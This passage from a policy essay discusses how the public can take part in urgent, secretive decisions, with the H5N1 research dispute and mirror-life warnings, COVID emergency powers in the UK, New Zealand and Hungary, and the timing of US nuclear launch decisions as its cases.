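Members of the general public had no part in any of this. The consultation widened from one country to eleven but still consisted of scientists and officials, many of whom had professional reasons to want the research shared. NIAID had paid for the work, yet its director joined the board's debate as a non-voting member. Ehrlich, a retired judge, regards this as an inherent conflict of interest. Lay members could not have judged how easily an attacker might repeat the experiments, but they could have helped decide, without seeing the methods, how much extra pandemic risk was worth accepting for better monitoring of bird flu. It is hard to know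 whether this would have changed the result. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues still considered the arguments about publication largely unresolved.

Ehrlich's main criticism is that the review came too late. Expert reports in 2004 and 2007 had already identified this type of experiment as deserving special scrutiny, so the funders should have examined it before it began, when there was no recipe to leak. A public discussion about whether to fund a type of experiment may draw attention to the idea, but if the discussion happens after the experiment has worked, there is already a document that could be dangerous to release.

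### American rules since the dispute

The US government released its first general policy on research of this kind on the first evening of the board's March 2012 meeting. Under the policy, funding agencies had to scrutinise proposals that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and any of seven kinds of result. HHS added stricter conditions for some H5N1 research in February 2013, after the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had discussed a draft with influenza researchers.

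Epstein considers the first of those conditions the most important. It allowed researchers to create a virus only if natural evolution could also produce it. Otherwise the research would guard against a disease that would probably never exist without it. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and criticises a later policy, from 2024, for omitting it. Ordinary people can debate a safety rule like this because they can understand it without knowing how to alter a virus.

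In 2014 federal laboratories reported a series of accidents, including shipments of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. On October 17 the White House stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS until it had adopted a new policy. Agencies could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The deliberations included two international symposia, a contractor's analysis of risks and benefits, a study by the biosecurity advisory board, and public comment. The board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began, and HHS adopted its new framework in December 2017, another 19 months later. The public part of the process therefore accounts for at most half of the wait.

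The 2017 rules kept the basic design of the 2013 rules, with a review above the funding agency. The May 2024 policy combined them with the broader rules on research that others might misuse. It required the benefits of the riskiest research to justify the danger, but like its predecessors it covered only government-funded research.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 led to another halt. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order targets those that make a pathogen more harmful. According to the University of Maine, NIH ended its support for projects that it classed as dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the others. The replacement policy arrived on July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

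The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission, and serious harm to society could follow. Those harms include information hazards. Purely computational work remains mostly outside the ban, although the White House will convene a group to monitor the combination of biology and AI. Agencies had until about October 18 to set up a single review body and until about November 17 to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will end only when both are in place.

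| Hold on research | Who imposed it | Who shaped what came next | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 moratorium, 2012–13 | 39 influenza researchers | Influenza researchers and NIH | 12 months |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | The White House | Scientists, a contractor, the advisory board, agencies and public commenters | 38 months to the HHS framework |
| Suspension from May 2025 | The President | The White House and federal agencies | 14 months to the new policy, then further months for guidance |

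The pause with the broadest deliberation took the longest, as sceptics would expect. But three cases with different scopes cannot show how much of the extra time was due to participation. A process run largely by officials still took more than a year to produce a policy.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could implement that policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive." The American Society for Microbiology objected in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the bans would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The suspension also shows what society can lose during a hold, because it has already stopped work that looks fairly safe. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*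 (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

### Mirror life and the decision to warn everyone

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists chose to publish a warning in *Science* about mirror life, which did not yet exist. Many molecules in living things can come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Mirror life would be organisms built from the opposite forms. The scientists wrote that such organisms might endanger other living things, and argued against creating them.

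Publicity made more sense for mirror organisms than for H5N1. Nobody could make a mirror organism, so the warning did not have to include instructions. The people most likely to make one first were skilled, well-intentioned scientists who might have gone ahead without knowing the danger, and a secret warning would have missed many of them. The public warning may also have given a hostile state the idea of making one, and nobody can measure that harm yet.

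Openness changed scientific opinion. Researchers around the world took up the question, according to CNRS Le Journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying in 2025 that almost everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. Nineteen months after the warning, the July 2026 policy barred American federal money for creating mirror organisms. The policy does not credit the scientists, but it is hard to imagine officials including such an obscure danger if nobody had publicised it.

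虎嗅网 reports that no government has formally outlawed mirror life research, and that scientists disagree about the American funding ban. That ban does not cover private money or foreign laboratories. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who are still campaigning to prohibit or heavily restrict the research. Still, scientists agreed on something close to a red line while the technology was hypothetical, which was much easier than agreeing on what to do with two finished manuscripts.

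### More people who know, more people who can publish

Participation can add people who know a secret, or people who have the power to publish it. These have very different effects.

If each person who knows a secret leaks it with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people leaks it is 1 − 0.999^n. This chance is about 0.5% for five people and 9.5% for a hundred.

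A panel usually joins a group of people who already know the secret, so the relevant risk is how much it adds to the chance of a leak. If every seat on the H5N1 board was filled, at least 40 people took part, and at this invented rate the chance of a leak was 3.9%. Adding nine lay members, as many as sat on the Cambridge review board, would have raised it to 4.8%. Adding a citizens' assembly of 100 instead would have raised it to 13.1%.

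In the earlier worked example, participation reduced expected harm by 6 units. If a leak causes 100 units of harm, the same as a wrong decision, the nine lay members add about 0.9 units of expected harm and the assembly adds about 9. The small panel is then worth including if it brings the full improvement, but the assembly would add more harm than it could prevent. A leak would have to be about seven times as harmful as a wrong decision before the nine members added more harm than they prevented, which might well be the case for information that could start a pandemic.

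The real leak rate is uncertain and probably differs by subject. Ehrlich reports that members of the H5N1 board had sworn to keep its discussions secret, but accounts of them still leaked, and some were inaccurate. People who gossip about a board's discussions may be much more careful with a method for making a dangerous virus.

A bigger problem arises when each laboratory can publish on its own. Suppose ten laboratories make the same discovery, which all of them should keep secret. Each decides independently and has a 0.05 probability of wrongly choosing to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. One publication is enough to release the information, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic laboratory. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If the laboratories instead vote, and publish only if at least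 six agree, the chance of wrongful publication falls to about three in a million.

That figure depends heavily on the laboratories making their errors independently. If there is a 1% chance that the same mistaken report has misled all ten, the vote goes wrong about 1% of the time, thousands of times more often than the simple calculation suggests. Giving every laboratory a veto doesn't solve the problem either. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless and useful paper, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it.

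A citizens' panel that votes on a shared decision therefore doesn't create the unilateralist's curse, and can help prevent it if the vote replaces separate decisions. Decisions in the H5N1 case were partly separate, because the board could not bind the journals or the laboratories, and the Dutch government invoked European export-control law. AI companies face the same problem when each decides alone whether to publish a model's weights. But a vote cannot fully remove the problem, because anyone who has seen the dangerous information can still publish it after losing the vote.

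### Ways to involve people without spreading the secret

The simplest compromise is to publish the rules for research but not the dangerous methods. People can debate which experiments a government should fund, and what chance of an accident is acceptable, without seeing those methods. NIH has used this approach for its general laboratory safety rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes six regional listening sessions, smaller meetings and an online portal, all before the agency published a draft in August. Anyone could then comment on the draft for two months.

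A general rule can leave the hardest questions open. The July 2026 policy depends on whether research could have "significant negative societal consequences," and 虎嗅网 reports that researchers find it hard to tell in advance which experiments would break the rules. A public debate about that phrase alone would settle little, so organisers could ask participants to apply a proposed rule to old cases whose details are already public, such as the H5N1 papers. Their answers would show officials which research the rule should cover, at little extra risk.

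Some decisions do require the secret details, and a government could give a few lay members security clearance to help make them. Ehrlich proposes a presidential commission whose members would represent a range of interests, including the public's, and have access to security information. The agency that funded a project would have only a limited role in discussing it. Ehrlich also wants community members on the committees that review risky research at each institution.

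The July 2026 policy adopts part of this idea. It encourages institutions to include local residents on their review panels and suggests non-disclosure agreements to protect sensitive information. But the national review body consists of officials and subject experts, and reserves no seats for lay members. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls this body "public-facing," which means mainly that it will name its members and publish an annual report. The policy normally gives the body 90 days to review a proposal, or 30 in urgent cases. Lay members who were already cleared and trained could probably work within either limit, so speed is a weak reason to leave them out.

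Clearance has other drawbacks. Vetting tends to exclude people with foreign ties or criminal records, and people who distrust the government may refuse to take part, so the members will not be representative of the population. Members also can't fully explain their reasons. When false stories spread about the H5N1 board's work, its members could not correct them without breaking confidentiality. Publishing the votes helps a little. The public could see from the 12–6 vote that well-informed people seriously disagreed, and the vote revealed nothing that would help someone make a virus.

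Delayed disclosure works best when a danger fades with time. For example, a flaw in the software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences is usually safer to discuss after the company has fixed it. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people demonstrating such a flaw to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard. But Lewis and colleagues point out that some information becomes more dangerous as laboratory techniques get cheaper. Releasing it on a fixed later date could then be more harmful than releasing it now, so it is safer to wait for a specific event, such as the arrival of a treatment, although secrecy can delay that event.

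### What secrecy can hide

In 2013, two papers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The researchers asked to withhold its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment. Few other laboratories could then check the claim or work on an antitoxin. When some eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than the papers had claimed and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution about information hazards can make a risk harder to assess.

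Secrecy had prolonged a false alarm, and it also made the researchers' motives harder to judge, because withholding the sequence kept competitors out of the field. A commentary that Lewis and colleagues quote calls it unethical to impede competing researchers for "personal, professional, or commercial motives." Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the researchers had such motives. Readers of an AI company's redacted safety report have the same difficulty, because a redaction might protect the public, protect the company's revenue or hide a mistake.

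Large institutions can also miss their own errors for years. According to *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, the United States discovered in 2015 that it had shipped live anthrax instead of inactivated anthrax 575 times, to eight countries, over a decade. A citizens' panel would probably not have noticed, since detecting live anthrax takes a laboratory test. An independent inspector who ran such tests would have had a better chance. The public may help most by insisting on such an inspector.

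Much of the information outsiders need to detect error and self-interest is safe to publish, including who sat on a committee, who paid for the research, how the members voted, and how often accidents occur. Changes that NIH (2026) proposed in August would require institutions to post the current membership of their biosafety committees online and would introduce standard forms for minutes and accident reports.

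## Pandemic emergency powers: acting first and answering for it later

The danger from a pandemic grows while people debate what to do, whereas influenza researchers could stop their experiments for a year while they argued about what to publish. In March 2020, governments took only days to close schools and tell people to stay at home, and they did most of the explaining later.

### The cost of a week

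Suppose that 1,000 people a day are catching a virus, that this number doubles every three and a half days, and that strict restrictions would make it halve every two weeks. A government that acts at once can expect about 20,000 more infections before the outbreak dies away. If it waits a week, daily infections reach 4,000 and it can expect about 96,000 more in total. It also has to keep the restrictions for four extra weeks to get back to 1,000 infections a day, so the delay restricts people's freedom for longer as well as causing more deaths. In the delay inequality, the harm from waiting was a fixed amount per month, but here it doubles twice a week.

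Real epidemics are less tidy, partly because people change their behaviour without being told to. The best-documented attempt to quantify the effect of a real delay comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett. The UK government advised people to isolate when ill and avoid social contact on March 16, 2020, and imposed a mandatory lockdown on March 23. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* summarises the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and calls February 2020 a lost month.

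The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) states that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that, according to modelling, this would have meant about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by July 1. The Inquiry rejects the criticism that the lockdown was wrong, but says it might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory measures had started sooner.

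The figure of 23,000 came from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. The UK's statistics regulator partly agreed. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, wrote that the Inquiry's executive summary overstated the certainty of the estimate by saying modelling had "established" it. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of compulsion. The Inquiry's secretary, Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, conceded that the wording was too definitive but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all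 the evidence.

Other critics doubt that the lockdown achieved much. Simmons, in the *Spectator*, cites evidence that infections peaked before lockdowns began, and notes that Sweden's first wave followed a nearly identical course. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that British deaths had peaked by April 10, earlier than policymakers expected. Covid deaths typically came about three weeks after infection, which would put the peak of infections around March 20. A comment article in *UnHerd* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average. That average covers lockdowns that began at very different stages of an epidemic, so it is a poor guide to the value of one week when infections are doubling.

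If the critics are right about when infections peaked, voluntary measures caused most of the decline, and the government could have introduced those earlier too. The dispute is mainly about whether the state needed to compel people. Both sides can accept that acting a week earlier would have saved lives, although 23,000 is too precise an estimate of how many.

### Who caused the delay

The British response was slow even though it involved no public deliberation. The health department gave misleading assurances about how well the country had prepared, and there were too few tests to show how far the virus had spread. The health secretary chaired the early meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, concludes that Prime Minister Boris Johnson should have taken over as chair by February 18, 2020, but he did not do so until early March.

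Scientific advisers were also cautious. According to the BBC, the Inquiry found that containment had failed by March 12, but that experts did not advise a change because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* says that until March 14 and 15, Whitty and the government's chief scientific adviser recommended delaying restrictions until nearer the peak. They thought people might tire of complying if the rules came too early and lasted too long.

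This was a prediction about what the public would tolerate. A survey in February could have helped test it within a few days. People don't always do what they tell pollsters they will, so the results would have been weak evidence, but the advisers had little better. Hallett later found that the "Stay at Home" message was effective in getting people to comply with the first lockdown.

The UK's four governments made decisions about the same virus in different ways, so comparing them is a rough test of whether involving more people slows decisions. The comparison below draws on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

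| Government | Who decided | What it did in autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, for England | The Prime Minister and those around him, often without the Cabinet | Imposed weak restrictions, then a national lockdown on November 5 |
| Scotland | A small group of ministers | Quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn |
| Wales | The whole Cabinet, mostly by consensus | Received advice to act on October 5 and began a two-week lockdown on October 23 |
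| Northern Ireland | A politically divided executive | Began a four-week lockdown on October 16, against advice that six weeks were needed |

Scotland fits the sceptics' view that small groups act faster, and Wales took 18 days to act on the advice it received. But power was also concentrated in London, and the UK government still acted too late. Four cases are too few to tell whether speed depended on the number of people involved, their competence or their willingness to impose restrictions.

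### Democracy and the speed of restrictions

Comparative studies cover more countries in less detail. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted five nationwide policies between January 15 and March 30, 2020, including closing schools and workplaces, cancelling public events and restricting movement. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how quickly countries adopted a policy after their first Covid case, allowing for differences such as wealth, hospital beds, population density and Covid deaths.

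More democratic countries were slower to adopt pandemic policies. Each extra point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy was associated with an adoption rate about 6% lower, mainly because of slower school and workplace closures, though this result was barely statistically significant (P = 0.048). Neighbouring countries had a much stronger influence. Each earlier adoption in the same region was associated with a rate about 32% higher. Almost 80% of the countries adopted the same four policies within two weeks, although their outbreaks, populations and health systems differed widely.

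The index measures things like fair elections and freedom of expression, not whether anybody asked citizens about closing schools. No OECD government had time for a citizens' assembly in March 2020. Democratic leaders may have hesitated because they cared more about liberty or feared the voters. Sebhatu and colleagues also warn that some countries that copied their neighbours may have locked down too early.

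Studies of more countries reach different conclusions about whether democracies responded more slowly. Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, examined 173 countries until October 2021 and found that democracies were slower to introduce lockdown measures and chose milder ones. But a study of 152 countries by Chen and colleagues, covered in the review *COVID-19 and democracy*, found that democracy did not significantly predict how quickly countries responded.

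*Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* found that less democratic countries acted earlier on average, but the gap between countries with high and low health preparedness scores was even larger. Countries above the median score introduced measures an average of 22 days after their first case, compared with 10 days for those below it. Well-prepared countries may have detected their first case sooner, which would make them look slower. They may also have trusted their preparations too much, as the UK did.

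### Trust and infection rates

Some advocates of participation argue that it saves time later, because people who trust their government follow the rules sooner. They usually cite a 2022 study in *The Lancet* by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, which compared infection and death rates in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for factors that governments could not quickly change, such as the age of the population. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted one another, had fewer infections, while scores for pandemic preparedness predicted very little.

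The researchers calculated that, if the relationship is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced global infections by about 13%. Doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40%.

Trust may not have caused the lower infection rates, because honest and competent governments probably both earn more trust and run better health services. Infection counts are also unreliable in countries with little testing. Even if trust does reduce infections, participation may not create trust. Danes trusted their government and each other long before anyone consulted them about Covid. Participation is also more likely to affect trust in government than trust between people, and trust in government had a much weaker association with infections.

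A proper test of the claim would introduce participation in some randomly chosen regions but not others, then compare how people behaved in the next emergency. Nobody has done this. The closest evidence is Arvai's experiment on public involvement in a NASA decision, but approving of a space mission is very different from staying at home for weeks.

Governments can also lose trust for reasons unrelated to consultation. Hallett found that proven and alleged rule-breaking by ministers and advisers undermined public confidence in their governments.

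### Two theories of emergency power

Legal scholars disagree about how much freedom a government should have in an emergency. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend deference to the executive in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that governments always trade liberty against security, and that an emergency changes the best balance. In their view, the executive has more information than judges or legislators and can act faster and in secret. Judges may spot some mistakes, but they will also block good measures, and the two professors see no reason to expect judges' intervention to do more good than harm. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion restrain American presidents far more than law does.

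The pandemic supports part of this theory, since no legislature could have written detailed lockdown rules in a weekend. But the British executive had the information, the powers and the advice of leading scientists, and it still lost a month. Deferring to the executive removes obstacles to action but doesn't make it act. Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that nobody has shown that Parliament or the courts would have acted sooner.

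Bruce Ackerman, also an American law professor, worries more about what happens afterwards. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), which is about terrorism, argues that the main danger to established democracies is a government that becomes too strong in the long run. Politicians who want to reassure a frightened public may restrict liberty permanently. Ackerman draws on the Roman Republic, where the consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not choose themselves. A dictator served for at most six months and could not be reappointed. Rome named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the time limit.

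Ackerman replaces the fixed term with a series of votes that require increasingly large majorities. The executive may act alone for a week or two, until the legislature can meet. A simple majority can then keep the emergency going for two months. The next two months need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. The longer an emergency lasts, the more opposition politicians have to agree that it is real, and it ends automatically if they don't. Ackerman also wants the opposition to have a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, since the government's own supporters have little reason to look for abuses.

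The scheme fits a terrorist attack better than a pandemic. If Ackerman's time limits had started running in the UK on March 23, 2020, the 80% rule would have applied from about early October, when the Inquiry thinks England needed a short lockdown. Just over a fifth of legislators could then have blocked the lockdown, unless the second wave counted as a new emergency. A legislature could avoid this problem by fully debating and passing an ordinary law for the rest of the pandemic, and Ackerman's rising thresholds would push it to do so.

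Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, reject a separate constitutional regime for emergencies. Ackerman himself acknowledges a related worry that officials who have special emergency powers will use them in moderate crises.

### From authorisation to review

Emergency powers can be both quick to use and temporary if a country settles who may act, what triggers the powers, when they end, who can renew them, and who reviews their use afterwards. New Zealand's response to Covid illustrates each of these, including some weak points.

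**Advance authorisation** is a rule, agreed before an emergency, that sets who may act, on what trigger and within what limits. New Zealand already had laws on civil defence emergencies (2002) and epidemics (2006), so ministers did not have to invent their powers during the outbreak. This is the easiest step at which to involve the public, because there is no emergency to limit the time available.

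**The trigger** is the condition that makes the powers available. It works better if the person who gains the powers can't activate them alone, as with the Roman consuls. In New Zealand, the prime minister could declare an epidemic only with the health minister's agreement and after a written recommendation from the top health official. A clear trigger also discourages hesitation if officials must explain publicly why they haven't acted once the condition is met.

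Emergency powers should expire after a set time unless somebody acts to keep them. New Zealand's state of national emergency, for example, lasted seven days at a time.

**Renewal** checks emergency powers only if someone other than the person using them decides whether to extend them. New Zealand's check was weak at first because a minister could extend the emergency every week, and did so until May 13, 2020. Parliament then passed a dedicated Covid law that would lapse unless members voted to renew it every 90 days. It rushed the bill through in two days, and a committee took public submissions only afterwards.

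**Retrospective review** publicly examines, after the event, whether those who acted kept to their limits and judged well. While New Zealand's Parliament was not sitting, a special committee with an opposition majority questioned ministers and officials in broadcast video meetings. The leader of the opposition chaired it, much as Ackerman would recommend. In August 2020, the High Court ruled that the stay-at-home order had been justified but was unlawful for its first nine days, because the government announced it before giving it a proper legal basis. A royal commission later examined the whole response.

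These checks did not prevent a fast lockdown, which began less than a month after New Zealand's first confirmed case. The court also found a real error within five months, without undoing a measure that had probably saved lives. It is harder to show that the committee's questions changed any decision.

Hungary's time limit on emergency powers failed. Under its constitution, emergency decrees lapsed after 15 days unless parliament allowed the government to extend them. On March 30, 2020, parliament voted 137 to 53 to let Viktor Orbán's government extend its decrees for as long as the emergency lasted, with no end date. Parliament ended that emergency in June, but another began in November. When the Covid emergency ended in 2022, the government had already declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine.

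Ackerman's thresholds would have made this more difficult. The 137 votes came from 69% of parliament's members, which was enough for the first two stages but short of the 70% needed after about four months. The government would then have needed a few more votes from outside its own ranks. But Orbán's party and its allies had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so they could have removed the thresholds. A time limit can protect a country from a government that keeps its powers through inertia, but it gives much less protection against one that can amend the constitution.

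Hungary's experience fits a wider pattern. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. Leaders who already wanted more power may have been readier to declare emergencies, and the crises themselves may have damaged democracy, so the emergency powers did not necessarily cause the decline. For the pandemic, Sebhatu and colleagues cite a forecast from spring 2020 that put democracy at medium or high risk of decline in 82 countries, but it does not show how many of them later declined.

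Governments can also avoid strict checks by choosing a different law. South Africa's constitution requires parliament's approval for a state of emergency to last beyond 21 days, and a 60% majority for every extension after the first. Ackerman praised this approach as one of the best partial solutions. But in 2020 the South African government used an ordinary disaster law, which let a minister extend the special powers month by month. The government kept extending them for two years without needing a 60% vote.

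The UK made a similar choice. Its Civil Contingencies Act would have required Parliament to approve emergency regulations within seven days. Ministers used public health law instead, and the House of Commons did not debate England's lockdown regulations until 39 days after they took effect, on May 4. Hallett found that using public health law allowed rapid action but reduced parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public.

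The Inquiry recommended that Parliament should normally vote before such regulations take effect. It said regulations that skip this vote should expire, typically within two months, and ministers should report on their emergency powers every two months. The UK government agreed that expiry dates and reports can be useful, but left governments to choose the procedure case by case. A future government could therefore choose weak checks again when it has the most reason to want them. The UK government did agree to review the Civil Contingencies Act by March 2027.

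A review also has to arrive in time to be useful. The Inquiry reported more than five and a half years after the first lockdown. It said governments had inexcusably repeated many of their mistakes in late 2020. A short public review that summer could have warned them. New Zealand's court ruling shows that a narrow question can be answered within months. A slower inquiry can then examine the rest, as the British one did with 166 witnesses and an exercise to collect ordinary people's experiences.

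### Citizens' panels during the pandemic

A few governments consulted randomly chosen citizens during the pandemic. France set up a panel of 35 people, chosen by lottery, to follow its vaccination campaign. The panel first met on January 16, 2021, about three weeks after the first injections, and by then the health authorities had proposed who should be vaccinated first. Its members passed their questions and concerns to the officials in charge, but it is hard to identify a major decision they changed.

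In spring 2021, three citizens' juries in England, with around 50 members in total, had the more useful task of examining three schemes for sharing patients' health data that the authorities had introduced in a hurry the year before. The jurors largely accepted that officials had been right to act first. They then considered which schemes should continue after the emergency, and on what terms. They most favoured OpenSAFELY, a system that lets researchers analyse medical records without taking copies away and keeps a public log of what they do.

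In 2022, the government made secure systems of this general kind its preferred way of giving researchers access to health data. An official review led by Ben Goldacre, one of OpenSAFELY's founders, had argued for the same policy, so the juries were only part of the reason. Still, the juries worked on a question with no urgent deadline, and the government could act on their preference for openness.

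### Which choices could wait

Governments had to decide within days how to reduce social contact in March 2020, and how to respond to the more transmissible Alpha variant once infections were rising that December. A panel that began work at either point would have finished long after its advice was useful. The public has to contribute to such decisions earlier, by helping to set powers and limits, or later, through review.

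In March 2020, nobody knew how much children spread the virus, so closing schools quickly was a defensible precaution. Closures after the first wave were harder to defend, because experts had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic and governments had the whole summer to decide what they would close first if it came. England's schools reopened after Christmas on January 4, 2021, and Johnson announced that evening that they would close to most pupils.

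Whether to close schools was largely a question of values. A government that had to limit infections to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed might keep schools open by closing pubs, shops or offices instead. Scientists could estimate how many infections each option would cause, but they had no special authority on whether a term of school mattered more than a winter of open pubs. Children's rights organisations told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that government decisions caused educational and psychological harm, much of which fell disproportionately on children. Hallett found that none of the four governments had examined the effects of school closures seriously enough.

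A panel could have reported more than three months before the schools closed again. The European Commission's recent panel on democratic resilience had 17 days for recruitment and nine weeks of online sessions. On that schedule, a panel that began recruiting on July 1, 2020, would have reported in late September. Its members could have ranked what should close first and said how much extra risk they would accept to keep classrooms open. Ministers would still have chosen the closing date, using the latest infection figures, and could have departed from the ranking if a new variant proved especially dangerous to children. Citizens' assemblies usually recruit only adults, so the organisers would have needed another way to hear from pupils.

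## Nuclear command: decisions made in minutes

Governments had days to respond to Covid in March 2020, but an American president who learns that nuclear missiles may be on their way has minutes, and nobody can recall a missile the United States fires in reply. No public process can work that fast. But many of the choices that shape the president's decision, including how little time there is to make it, are made in peacetime.

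### From detection to launch

The United States keeps about 400 nuclear missiles in underground silos. They can't move out of the way of an attack, so the launch procedure lets the president fire them before the incoming warheads land. Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) puts the flight time at about 30 minutes for a missile from the other side of the world and 15 minutes for one from a submarine closer to the coast. The times below come from Blair, who co-founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, and from Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025).

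| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites spot the heat of the rocket engines and alert command centres | Almost immediate |
| Assessment | Warning crews judge whether North America is under attack | Within 3 minutes of the first reports |
| Confirmation | Ground radars pick up missiles in mid-flight | About 10 minutes after launch |
| Conference | Officers connect the president to advisers, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options | As little as 30 seconds for the briefing |
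| Decision | The president chooses an option or waits | 6 minutes or less in some scenarios |
| Order | The president proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order to launch crews | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | About 2 minutes for silos, 15 for submarines |

If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, the assessment, briefing, order and silo launch take about half of that time. Finding the president and setting up the call take some of the rest. Knight-Boyle reports expert estimates of less than ten minutes for the decision, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. A president might have to decide before radar has confirmed what the satellites detected.

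The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Advisers can object, but the president needs nobody's agreement, and the defence secretary does not have to confirm the order. This power began partly as a way to control the military, by giving the decision to an elected civilian rather than a general. Knight-Boyle writes that the war secretary and the army's chief of staff approved the July 1945 order to drop atomic bombs on Japan, and suggests that President Truman took charge of nuclear weapons that August partly because others had left him out of the planning. Sole authority became formal policy in 1948.

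Even the president's own advisers struggle to join the decision at this point, so a public body such as a citizens' panel or a committee of Congress could not, however well it had trained. Blair reports that during exercises and real alerts over the previous decade, calls often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the line. Members of a public body would also have to know secret war plans.

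Other people have much more influence before a crisis, through a form of advance authorisation. The president issues written guidance on what nuclear weapons are for, the defence secretary and senior officers turn it into more detailed instructions, and planners choose the targets. Lawyers review the resulting options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase close to the president. The president may choose among them in six minutes, but officials took months or years to write them. The law requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified description of new guidance, so Congress could debate the principles behind the options without seeing the targets.

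### False alarms and longer decision windows

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) recounts that a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighter planes took off and missile crews received a preliminary warning. Officers then checked the raw data from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

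Another false alarm came closer to reaching the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Blair about a night-time call reporting 220 Soviet missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. He was about to wake Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a mistake. The year is uncertain. Blair dates the alarm to 1979 but blames a faulty computer chip, which Chambers and colleagues identify as the cause of a false alarm in 1980.

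Chambers and colleagues point out that officers caught every past false alarm before a president had to decide whether to launch. In 1979, however, the checks took about as long as a president might have for the whole decision.

A made-up example shows why a few extra minutes matter. Suppose a real attack comes once in a thousand years and a convincing false alarm once in twenty. There are then 50 false alarms for every real attack, so any given alarm is about 98% likely to be false. If the extra minutes allow checks that expose 99% of the false alarms, one in three of the remaining alarms is false, which is far lower but still much too high to justify starting a nuclear war.

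Governments can give leaders more time to decide by getting better warning or by making it safer to wait. Submarines at sea make waiting safer because an enemy can't easily find them and their crews can wait months for an order. A president who holds fire during an attack may lose the silos but can still retaliate later. Survivable forces in effect allow an interim rule of not firing until somebody has confirmed the attack.

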